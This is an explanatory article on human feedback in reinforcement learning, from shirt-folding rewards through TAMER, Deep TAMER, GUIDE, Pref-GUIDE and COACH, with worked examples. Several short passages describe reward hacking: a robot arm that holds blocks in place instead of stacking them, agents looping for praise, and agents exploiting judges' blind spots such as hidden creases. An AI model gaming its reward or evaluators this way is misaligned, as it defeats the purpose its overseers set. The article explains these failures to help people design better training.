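# Human feedback in reinforcement learning: rewards, corrections and judgements of performance

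## How a person can take part in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In human-in-the-loop (or interactive) reinforcement learning, a person takes part while the agent is still learning. The person may approve or disapprove of what the agent does, take the controls and correct it, or judge how well it performed. Researchers have applied these methods to video games, robots and chatbots. They use such methods mainly when nobody can write down a satisfactory reward, or when the agent's mistakes would be too damaging.

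Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a person has to choose the agent's possible actions, the information it works from and its reward before learning can begin. In human-in-the-loop methods, people also contribute during training, in response to what the agent has done.

### Why folding a shirt is hard to reward

Most people can tell at a glance whether a two-armed robot has folded a T-shirt well, but the program that trains the robot needs a rule that turns images or measurements into a number.

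The simulated round of the LeHome Challenge 2026, a robotics competition on garment folding, used a geometric rule to judge folds. Each garment had marked points, and a fold succeeded if the distance between points that should meet, such as those on the two sleeves, was below a threshold and the distance between points that should stay apart was above one. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the system that won this round and the problems with the rule. A fold that barely met the thresholds got the same score as a tight one, so Larchenko added a bonus for the tightest fifth of successful folds. Larchenko also gave a partial reward for reaching an intermediate fold, but the points could satisfy that condition while the rest of the garment was in a state that made success unlikely. The program therefore withdrew the partial reward whenever an attempt failed. In the final, which used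 a physical robot, a jury scored the results.

Another approach is to penalize a list of specific faults. *ALOE* (2026), a study of robot training that includes laundry, sets the reward at 0 for a neatly folded garment and −1 for each step before that. It adds a separate penalty if the gripper closes on nothing or on several layers of cloth, or if the robot shakes the garment repeatedly, starts folding before flattening, flattens again halfway through, hits the table or runs out of time. The list can only include faults that its designers foresaw, and someone still has to decide what counts as neat.

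Rewards for partial progress need a measure of progress. Elapsed time is easy to use but unreliable, because demonstrators take very different amounts of time to flatten a shirt. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that the same fully flattened shirt can therefore count as anything from 20% to 80% done. Distance from a target shape is a more direct measure. *Robot Deformable Object Manipulation via NMPC-generated Demonstrations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends each folding attempt with a score of 100 − 200e, where e is the remaining error, and adds 3 points whenever a step reduces the error markedly. But a reward based on distances between cloth particles can leave learning stuck at a mediocre arrangement that small changes do not improve, according to *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025). A bonus for forward steps is safe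 only if backward steps lose as much reward, because otherwise an agent can earn the bonus repeatedly by undoing its own work. Taylor mentions an agent that rode a bicycle in circles and another whose boat got stuck in a loop of rewards instead of completing its task.

A robot can also follow a rule exactly but miss its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated robot arm earned reward for every block within 5 centimetres of its place in a tower. It learned to hold the top two blocks in place with its gripper and never let go, so the researchers had to add another term to the reward to make it move its hand away.

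Hand-written rewards can still be useful. Larchenko's system used one and folded 79.6% of the garments in the simulated round. But *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards in general as laborious to build, hard to tune and often out of line with the designer's intent, and the shirt example supports this. In *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face's account of building a T-shirt-folding robot, evaluators used both kinds of assessment, giving points for each completed step and a separate mark from 1 to 5 for how the finished fold looked.

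### States, actions, returns and advantages

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as the possible arrangements of the shirt and the robot's arms, with a probability for each of being the starting state;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
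- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

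A simplified folding task shows how the remaining terms work. The shirt lies spread out but wrinkled. The robot can fold it at once or smooth it first. A good fold earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Folding at once gives a good fold 40% of the time, and smoothing first raises this to 90%. For now, there is no discounting (γ = 1).

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In the wrinkled state, it is 0.4 for folding at once and 0.9 for smoothing. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. A policy that picks each action half the time has V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Estimates of Q or V are called value functions. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

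| Action in the wrinkled state | Q | Advantage if the policy smooths half the time (V = 0.65) | Advantage if the policy smooths nine times in ten (V = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold at once | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Smooth first | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

Smoothing leads to a good fold equally often under both policies, but its advantage shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 because the better policy already smooths nearly every time.

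Discounting lowers the value of smoothing, because smoothing delays the reward by one step. With γ = 0.9, the action value of smoothing falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is still higher than the 0.4 for folding at once. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so smoothing is worth 0 and the agent learns to skip it.

The agent does not know any of these numbers in advance and has to estimate them from experience. It cannot find out that smoothing works if its policy never smooths. On-policy algorithms learn only from rollouts produced by the current policy. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from other experience, such as rollouts produced by an older policy or by a person at the controls. They usually store this experience in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it, so that one costly minute on a real robot can be used for many updates.

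### Three kinds of signal on one rollout

Suppose the robot spends one minute trying to fold the shirt. It spreads the shirt out and folds the left sleeve cleanly. Thirty seconds in, its gripper closes on two layers instead of one and drags the front of the shirt askew. The robot carries on, and the folded shirt is crooked.

A person watching live could press a button for "bad" about 32 seconds in. This is evaluative feedback, a reward supplied by hand, and it takes little skill. The press does not identify which movement of the last few seconds was at fault, or what the robot should have done. It can also be unclear which quantity the press measures. If the person presses "good" when the robot smooths a wrinkled shirt, the press could stand for the immediate reward of that step (0 in the example above), its action value (0.9) or its advantage (0.25 at first, 0.05 once the robot has improved).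 Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a lack of feedback can also count as silent agreement, though the person may just have looked away.

Alternatively, the person could take control as the gripper closes, release the cloth, pick up a single layer and hand control back. This period of control is an intervention, and the movements in it are corrective actions. They show what to do in that exact state, but not how bad the robot's own action was or whether the person's way is the best one or merely one that works. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that human interventions can themselves be suboptimal. An intervention also implies a judgement that the robot should change what it was doing, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) observes that an algorithm loses this judgement if it stores corrections as ordinary experience. Worse, if the shirt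 then turns out well, the good result can raise the estimated value of the mistake that came before the intervention.

Finally, the person could watch the recording afterwards and mark it as a failure, give it two points out of five, or say that another attempt was better. This is a performance judgement, which covers the whole result, including qualities that no sensor measures. The person doesn't need to be able to do the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such guidance to that of a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete the coach could never match. The judgement contains no specific information about the thirtieth second, so the algorithm has to work out which of many actions spoiled the fold, a problem known as credit assignment.

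Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and that comparisons are less subjective, but each one conveys little information. Success labels depend on the evaluators' criteria, so the same rollout could be a success in one paper and a failure in another. In *RARM* (2026), a folded shirt counts as a success only if the robot completed three stages in order and the result lies within a set area of the table. In *ViVa* (2026), the fold must be neat and the shirt back in its basket within 300 seconds.

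People can also demonstrate the whole task, which *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists among the ways of helping an agent learn. A demonstration recorded in advance cannot respond to the agent's own mistakes. For this reason, many methods that use corrections start with demonstrations to teach the basic skill, then use corrections to deal with what goes wrong afterwards.

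### Changing the experience, and choosing from it

Sampling, in reinforcement learning, covers both how training experience comes about and how an algorithm selects from it. People can affect either.

An intervention changes the experience the robot learns from. After the takeover at the thirtieth second, the rest of the rollout passes through states with a straight shirt and a single-layer grip, which the robot might seldom have reached alone. A button press doesn't change the current rollout unless the agent learns fast enough to change course within it, and a judgement given afterwards can only affect later rollouts. Interventions also add examples of how to recover from the policy's own errors. A policy that has learned only from clean demonstrations has no such examples, a form of distribution shift.

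Larchenko tried to collect recovery data using as little human time as possible. The program saved the state of the simulation when a promising attempt went wrong. A person loaded that state, spent a few seconds repairing the garment by remote control, and then let the policy continue. If the policy finished the fold, the episode became a demonstration. This helped little in simulation, because the simulated robot was so hard to steer that the policy soon folded better than Larchenko could. Larchenko counts the same kind of tool on the real robot among the most useful of the project.

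When there is more experience than anyone can use, one choice is which parts to show the person. The agent might ask for feedback only at moments when its predictions are uncertain or it has stopped making progress. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a progress-based rule on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube. The rule matched the success rate of full feedback with about half as much feedback. Asking at random did comparably well, so choosing moments by progress contributed little to the saving on this task. When people volunteer feedback, they choose which moments to comment on, and Metz and colleagues warn that these may not be typical of the agent's behaviour.

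The other choice is which experience to learn from, and how often. Larchenko's program sampled each video frame with a probability proportional to e^A, where A is the estimated advantage, scaled and limited to the range from −2 to 2. A frame at the top of the range was therefore used in training about 55 times as often as one at the bottom. Weighting examples in the training objective has the same effect on average. Chen and colleagues did this with human demonstrations of T-shirt folding, giving more weight to the parts where a learned model detected progress. Their robot folded a flattened shirt in 83% of attempts and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary imitation.

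### Why a person cannot simply replace the reward function

Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why it is usually impractical for a person to supply the reward at every step, even though people easily recognise a good fold.

Most obviously, scoring every moment of a task takes a person far more effort than judging whole attempts. Hugging Face's recordings of people folding shirts by remote control last about 131 hours and contain 14.1 million frames. Scoring each frame for one second would take a person roughly 3,900 hours, or more than five months without a break. Judging each recording once would require only 5,688 judgements. This is why many methods use judgements of whole attempts, despite the credit-assignment problem that comes with them.

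Another obstacle is that people take time to respond. A standard algorithm needs the reward straight after the action, so either training waits for the person or the reward arrives late and may be credited to the wrong action. Simulations can run faster than real time, but much of that advantage is lost if they have to wait for a person.

The last problem is inconsistency. Few people could say whether a half-folded sleeve deserves 0.6 or 0.7, and fewer would give the same answer an hour later. People may also raise their standards as the robot improves, and stop praising a fold they praised early in training. The same behaviour then receives different numbers at different stages, and an algorithm that treats those numbers as a fixed reward will be trying to maximise something that keeps changing.

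Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use less human feedback. Some train a reward model to predict how a person would judge behaviour they haven't seen. Others keep whatever reward is available and use people only to steer the agent away from trouble.

### Four questions for any method

These choices make the methods hard to compare by their results alone, especially as they tackle different tasks. Four questions bring out the differences.

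- What must the person know? Taylor's example is a pilot, who can demonstrate flying, and a layperson, who can still approve, disapprove or prefer one flight to another. Correcting a robot requires skill with its controls as well as knowledge of the task.
- What does the algorithm assume the signal means? It may treat a press of the button as a reward, a value or an advantage, and a takeover as an example to copy, as evidence of a mistake, or as both. If the assumption does not fit what people do, more feedback will not repair it.
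- What does the signal cost? Counting button presses or corrections can understate the burden. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that robot systems which learn from interventions generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and carry out the correction. The operator has to keep watching even when nothing goes wrong. Somebody who rates recordings can do it later, in any order.
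- What happens when the person is wrong? Occasional slips may average out over many signals. Consistent errors do not, and Kaufmann and colleagues list among the known risks that an agent may learn to exploit them. If the judges see the shirt only from above, for instance, a fold with its creases hidden underneath earns full marks, and training will favour it if it is quicker to make.

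## TAMER: learning to predict a trainer's approval

The simplest way to learn from a trainer's button presses is to treat them as the reward. "Good" counts as +1, "bad" as −1, and a standard algorithm maximises the discounted sum. Several early systems worked roughly like this. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes Cobot, a program that joined conversations in a text-based virtual world and learned from its users' rewards and punishments, and an agent by Thomaz and Breazeal that added the trainer's presses to the ordinary task reward. The weakness of this approach is that sensible praise can produce a bad reward function.

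### How praise creates a loop

Suppose a trainer wants the robot to fold a shirt and put it in a basket. The trainer gives +1 each time the robot flattens the shirt, folds the left sleeve or folds the right one. The robot can then put the shirt in the basket, which earns +5 and ends the attempt, or shake it out, which earns −1 and takes the robot back to the start.

Each of these presses is reasonable, but a robot that maximises their discounted sum will fold and unfold the same shirt indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, one trip round the loop takes four steps and is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 − 0.97 = 2.00, so repeating it forever is worth 2.00 / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 50.8. Folding the shirt once and putting it in the basket is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 × 5, or about 7.8.

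This is a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain. The trainer could remove the incentive by giving −3 for shaking out the shirt, or by making the basket worth 50. A less far-sighted robot would also finish the task, because with a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 6.4 and the endless loop is worth 5.8.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people's feedback contains such cycles. They asked 39 people online to teach virtual dogs in a nine-tile yard to follow a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Participants saw one move at a time, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

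The researchers then added up the feedback along routes that led back to their starting point. One six-step route, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20. When they used each person's responses as a reward function with a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy went in circles for 38 of the 39 participants. Sixteen participants praised almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth.

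A further experiment found no sign that people cut their praise when a dog began to exploit it. In the experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs, again shown as dogs, over ten short "days". Four of the programs maximised reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence about which action the trainer wanted. Participants taught all six to stay on the path, but they could not get the reward-maximising dogs to finish the task, because these dogs kept returning for more praise. In simulations, the same programs learned the task from an artificial trainer that punished backward steps and gave its large reward only for reaching the house.

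Praise does fade eventually. When another group watched a dog perform perfectly seven days in a row, their total feedback for the six-step loop fell to about zero, although they still praised the individual correct steps. The next section covers a method built around feedback that changes this way.

The cycles also matter only to a learner that values future feedback. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an early report of the dog experiments, point out that a learner that ignores future feedback behaves the same way whether it maximises praise or does what earns praise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the same problem "positive circuits" and attribute it to people's bias towards positive feedback, combined with high discount factors.

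### Predicting the next press

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had by then proposed another use for the presses. Their method is called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It trains a model to predict how the trainer will respond to each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent ignores the task's own reward, if there is one. At each time step:

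1. The agent observes the state s and computes Ĥ(s, a), the predicted human signal, for every available action a.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. The trainer may press a key, which gives a signal h.
4. After a press, the program computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model to reduce it. Without a press it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

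This is regression, the statistical task of fitting a function to examples. Knox and Stone used a linear model, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features describing the state and the action.

In the wrinkled shirt example, the model might store one number for each action: 0.2 for folding at once and 0 for smoothing first. The robot folds at once and the trainer presses "bad". The error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. If each update corrects half the error, the prediction for folding drops by 0.6 to −0.4. Smoothing now has the higher prediction, so the robot tries it next time. The trainer's disapproval therefore makes the agent explore, and Knox and Stone needed no random actions in their experiments. This fails if the trainer does not know about the best action.

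The predictions need not match the trainer's signals exactly, as long as they rank the actions in the same order. This helps when the trainer has given few signals.

Choosing actions by predicted approval alone is equivalent to treating the trainer's presses as a reward with a discount factor of 0, and it removes the loop. Once both sleeves are folded, the robot predicts a press of +5 for putting the shirt in the basket and −1 for shaking it out, so it puts the shirt in the basket. It ignores the praise it could get by going round the loop again.

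Ignoring the future is normally a handicap, and it made the robot in the earlier folding example skip smoothing. A human trainer can solve this by pressing "good" for smoothing, knowing that it will help later. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018) explicitly assume that people give feedback on an action's long-term effects, so the signal describes the return and the algorithm does not have to work backwards from later rewards.

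TAMER therefore depends on trainers who can foresee the consequences of an action and whose feedback reflects those consequences. A discount factor of 0 does not help with the 16 participants who praised nearly every step on the path, because the dog has no reason to go to the house if walking towards it and walking away from it earn equal praise.

### Crediting a late press

Because people take time to respond, an agent that makes several decisions a second will have taken more steps before the press arrives. Knox and Stone handle this by assuming a probability distribution for the delay, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. Each recent step then gets a share of the press, called its credit, equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to that step.

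Suppose that any delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely and that the agent makes a decision every 0.15 seconds. The possible delays span 0.6 seconds, so each step that falls entirely within that window covers a quarter of it.

| When the step took place (seconds before the press) | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.25 |
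| 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0 |

If the steps do not line up with the window, five of them share the press and the two at the ends get less.

The program then compares the press with the weighted average of its predictions. If it predicted 0.4 for one of the four steps and 0 for the others, the average is 0.1. A press of +1 leaves an error of 0.9, and each step's features get a quarter of the weight in the correction. Most of those steps probably had nothing to do with the press, but over many presses a good action will occur alongside different actions, so the misplaced credit tends to average out. Actions that always occur together remain hard to separate.

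### The first experiments: Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks, and at least a quarter of the trainers for each could not program. In Tetris, nine people trained an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so each press could be matched to a single placement. Trainers had two practice runs, and the third run counted. Knox and Stone's instructions for trainers without a computing background allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real training.

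By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for algorithms that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
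| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was useful within minutes, but the best automatic methods eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

The other task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The car made a decision about every 0.15 seconds, so this task needed the credit calculation, and Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Nineteen people took part. On average, their agents did better over the first five attempts than a standard algorithm tuned to do well over twenty, and about as well after that. Agents trained by the best five people stayed ahead of the algorithm,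 while those trained by the worst five fell somewhat behind it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

The 2009 agents relied on features that the researchers had designed for each task. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from the images on a screen. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it curve once. According to the paper, leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training, probably because the game rarely gives points.

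A deep network normally needs far more examples than a person can supply in a few minutes. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of their system before any human training began. They used recordings of random play to train an encoder, a network that compressed two successive screens, or 51,200 numbers, into 100. Only a small network, which predicted approval from these 100 numbers, had to learn from the trainer.

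The program also reused feedback. It stored every signal in a replay buffer, together with the time steps the signal might refer to, and drew training batches from the buffer every 10 steps. People gave a signal only about once every 25 steps, so most of the learning came from old feedback. The program also made an update after each new signal, so that the trainer's latest opinion had some effect at once.

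Deep TAMER also handles the trainer's delay differently. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a press could refer to anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, or about 76 steps at 20 frames per second. The original TAMER compares the value of a press with the average prediction for the steps in its window, while Deep TAMER moves each step's prediction towards that value separately, weighted by that step's credit.

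Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes. After 15 minutes, they had passed the score of a professional games tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three matched them. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and nor did the original TAMER, which five other people trained on the same images.

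In 2017 this was a striking reduction in training time. Beating trainers who had played only two games is a modest achievement, but it shows that a person can teach a skill without having mastered it. Bowling also suits the method because anyone can tell whether a ball is heading for the pins.

### GUIDE: a stand-in for the trainer

Many people will keep pressing buttons to give feedback for only about fifteen minutes. Li and colleagues report that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. In one of these studies, the agent was designed to perform worse whenever feedback slowed down. People responded with more feedback, but the agents ended up less capable. To find a signal that takes less effort, Li and colleagues filmed 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, using key presses to train an agent to play a version of Super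 Mario. In a later simulation, they showed that an agent could learn from feedback predicted from the trainers' facial expressions alone.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) changed both the interface and the algorithm. The trainer moves a mouse pointer up and down in a window beside the game, and its position gives a score between −1 and +1 at every step. GUIDE assumes a fixed delay, of 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games, instead of spreading the score over a range of earlier steps.

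GUIDE also returns to using the human signal as a reward. It adds the human's score to the game's own reward and passes the total to DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.99. Positive reward cycles can appear under these conditions. In the maze games, however, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, which earns 10. The highest human score only cancels the lost point, so going in circles cannot produce a net gain.

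While the person gives feedback, a second neural network learns to predict it from the state and action, much as TAMER's model does. After the person leaves, this network supplies the feedback so that training can continue.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithms or tasks, many more than the handful in most earlier studies of this kind. Participants trained agents in three games:

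- Bowling, a modified version of the Atari game;
- Find Treasure, in which the agent searches a maze that it can see only in part;
- Hide-and-Seek, in which it has to catch a moving opponent in a maze.

In the maze games, a human trainer gave feedback for 10 minutes, and the learned substitute then gave it for another 10. GUIDE achieved a success rate up to 30% higher than DDPG without human feedback, and reached DDPG's level in half the time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues adapted to these games. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

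The comparison with Deep TAMER does not show which change was responsible, because GUIDE had finer-grained feedback, looked further ahead and could also learn from the game's reward, which Deep TAMER does not use. Results also varied with the trainer. The 15 participants who scored best on six short cognitive tests taken beforehand produced better agents than the group as a whole. Scores on two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted how well the agents performed.

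### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores within five seconds

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of these 50 people and found a problem with the substitute trainer. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen put this down to the shifting standards mentioned earlier, where people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for its goal.

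Suppose a trainer scores exploring 0.8 and standing still 0.3 in the second minute. By the eighth minute, the trainer has become stricter and scores them −0.1 and −0.6. The two scores for exploring contradict each other, but the trainer preferred exploring to standing still both times.

Pref-GUIDE therefore converts the scores into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive short clips, covering about five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. Pref-GUIDE then trains a reward model to agree with these comparisons, using a method explained in a later section. Trainers do nothing different, because the comparisons come from scores they have already given.

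A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. It combines the models' votes on each pair of clips into a label between 0 and 1, with middle values when the models disagree. It then trains a final reward model on these labels.

Ji and Chen recruited no new participants. They took the agents from the end of the human phase, after 5 minutes of feedback in Bowling and 10 in each maze game, and trained them without a person for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. Using feedback from the 15 people with the best test scores, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. Using feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, so local comparisons cannot make up for poor feedback.

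The voting version did best in all three games with either group. In the maze games, it also outperformed a detailed reward written by experts. Pooling everyone's data to train one model worked better in Bowling but worse in both mazes, where people's judgements of similar behaviour conflicted more.

With fifty people giving 10 minutes each, voting takes more than eight hours of human feedback for one maze game. Voting also corrects only the mistakes that differ from person to person. If most trainers praise any movement along the path, as many of the dog trainers did, the majority vote will be to praise it.

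## COACH: feedback that depends on how the agent already behaves

TAMER's model predicts one level of approval for each action in each state, which assumes that the trainer's opinion of that action stays the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption and found that people may praise or punish the same action depending on how the agent behaved before. The paper then introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm designed for such feedback.

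### The same step from a bad dog and a good dog

Fatigue could explain why trainers give less feedback over time, but not why they would switch from praise to punishment, so MacGlashan and colleagues looked for such a switch.

In an online experiment, people were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing a patch of green tiles. They were told that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

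Each dog made the trip three times, following a script that the feedback could not change. On the first two trips, the dog took a bad, alright or good route, depending on the participant's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared participants' responses to the first step of that third trip, which was identical for everyone.

| Behaviour on trips 1 and 2 | Behaviour on trip 3 | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
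|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

Individual responses varied widely, and the average after a bad dog was only just distinguishable from zero. But feedback after a bad dog differed clearly from feedback in each of the other two groups, which did not differ detectably from each other.

A fixed reward function assigns one number to a given step from a given tile, so it cannot represent praise for that step early in training and punishment for it later. A method that fits such a function will average the two and treat the disagreement as noise.

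Adding human feedback to an existing reward has the same problem. Classical theory describes extra rewards that speed up learning and are guaranteed not to change which policy is best. But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this guarantee applies to fixed signals, while feedback changes during training.

### The advantage changes sign too

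MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a better model of human feedback and illustrate this with three actions. Suppose the action values are 0, 1 and 2, and the agent almost always takes the same action. The state value V is then roughly the value of that action.

| Action | Q | Advantage if the agent usually takes the worst action (V = 0) | Advantage if it usually takes the middle action (V = 1) | Advantage if it usually takes the best action (V = 2) |
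|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Middle | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Best | 2 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

The middle action has an advantage of +1 for an agent that usually takes the worst action and −1 for one that usually takes the best. Similarly, the alright route is an improvement after a bad dog's route and a decline after a good dog's.

The advantage also fits how animal trainers learn to respond more strongly to bigger improvements and to praise a good action less as it becomes routine. The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so an agent cannot keep receiving praise for a habit. Human praise fades less completely, as in the dog experiments by Ho and colleagues.

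The feedback for the dog that was alright throughout is harder to explain. Its step was no better or worse than usual, so the advantage was zero, but participants gave it −18.3 on average. They may have been punishing it for falling short of the best route. The experiment therefore supports the claim that feedback depends on earlier behaviour more strongly than the claim that feedback equals the advantage.

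In this example, the gap between any two actions is the same in every column, because a change in habit shifts all the advantages in a column equally. This may be one reason Ji and Chen's short-range comparisons often worked better than raw scores.

### Replacing the critic with a person

COACH is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of the expected return J, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, is proportional to

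∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) ],

where E is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Multiplying it by Q pushes the policy hardest towards actions with high returns.

Subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the action leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so equal pushes towards every action, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, cancel out. Subtracting V(s) turns Q into the advantage:

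∇J = E[ A(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) ].

To estimate the advantage, an actor-critic algorithm trains a second model, the critic, alongside the policy, which is the actor. The critic predicts the state value, V(s). After each step, it computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better the step turned out than expected. If the critic's values are accurate, this equals the advantage on average.

If a person's feedback f also equals the advantage on average, the critic is unnecessary. COACH puts f in its place:

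θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a | s),

where α is the learning rate. COACH needs no task reward, no value function and no model of the trainer.

Suppose the shirt-folding robot is equally likely to smooth a wrinkled shirt or fold it at once. It stores a preference for each action and converts the two preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the preference. The robot smooths the shirt, and the trainer presses "good" (f = 1). With a learning rate of 0.5, the preference for smoothing rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and the preference for folding falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of smoothing to 0.62. If that probability had already been 0.90, the same press would have raised it only to 0.91. Pressing "bad" lowers the probability of the action the robot just took, and giving no feedback leaves the probabilities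 unchanged.

### What the convergence result assumes

The word "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a proof that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. This holds if the average feedback for each action equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) is any quantity that does not depend on the action. Feedback equal to either the advantage or Q meets this condition.

The condition only has to hold on average, so random mistakes do no lasting harm, but a consistent bias towards one action does. Trainers cannot see the probabilities inside the program, so they have to judge the agent's habits by watching it. Pressing +1 or −1 can show whether an action was better than usual, but not by how much.

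Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH also fails to account for the discount factor. In their example, going right earns 10 immediately, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. If the trainer reports these rewards, COACH learns to go left whatever the discount factor. It can also settle on a poor policy if the trainer marks each action as correct or incorrect. Shah and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that their version converges with either kind of feedback, and with feedback equal to the advantage, as long as the trainer is consistent.

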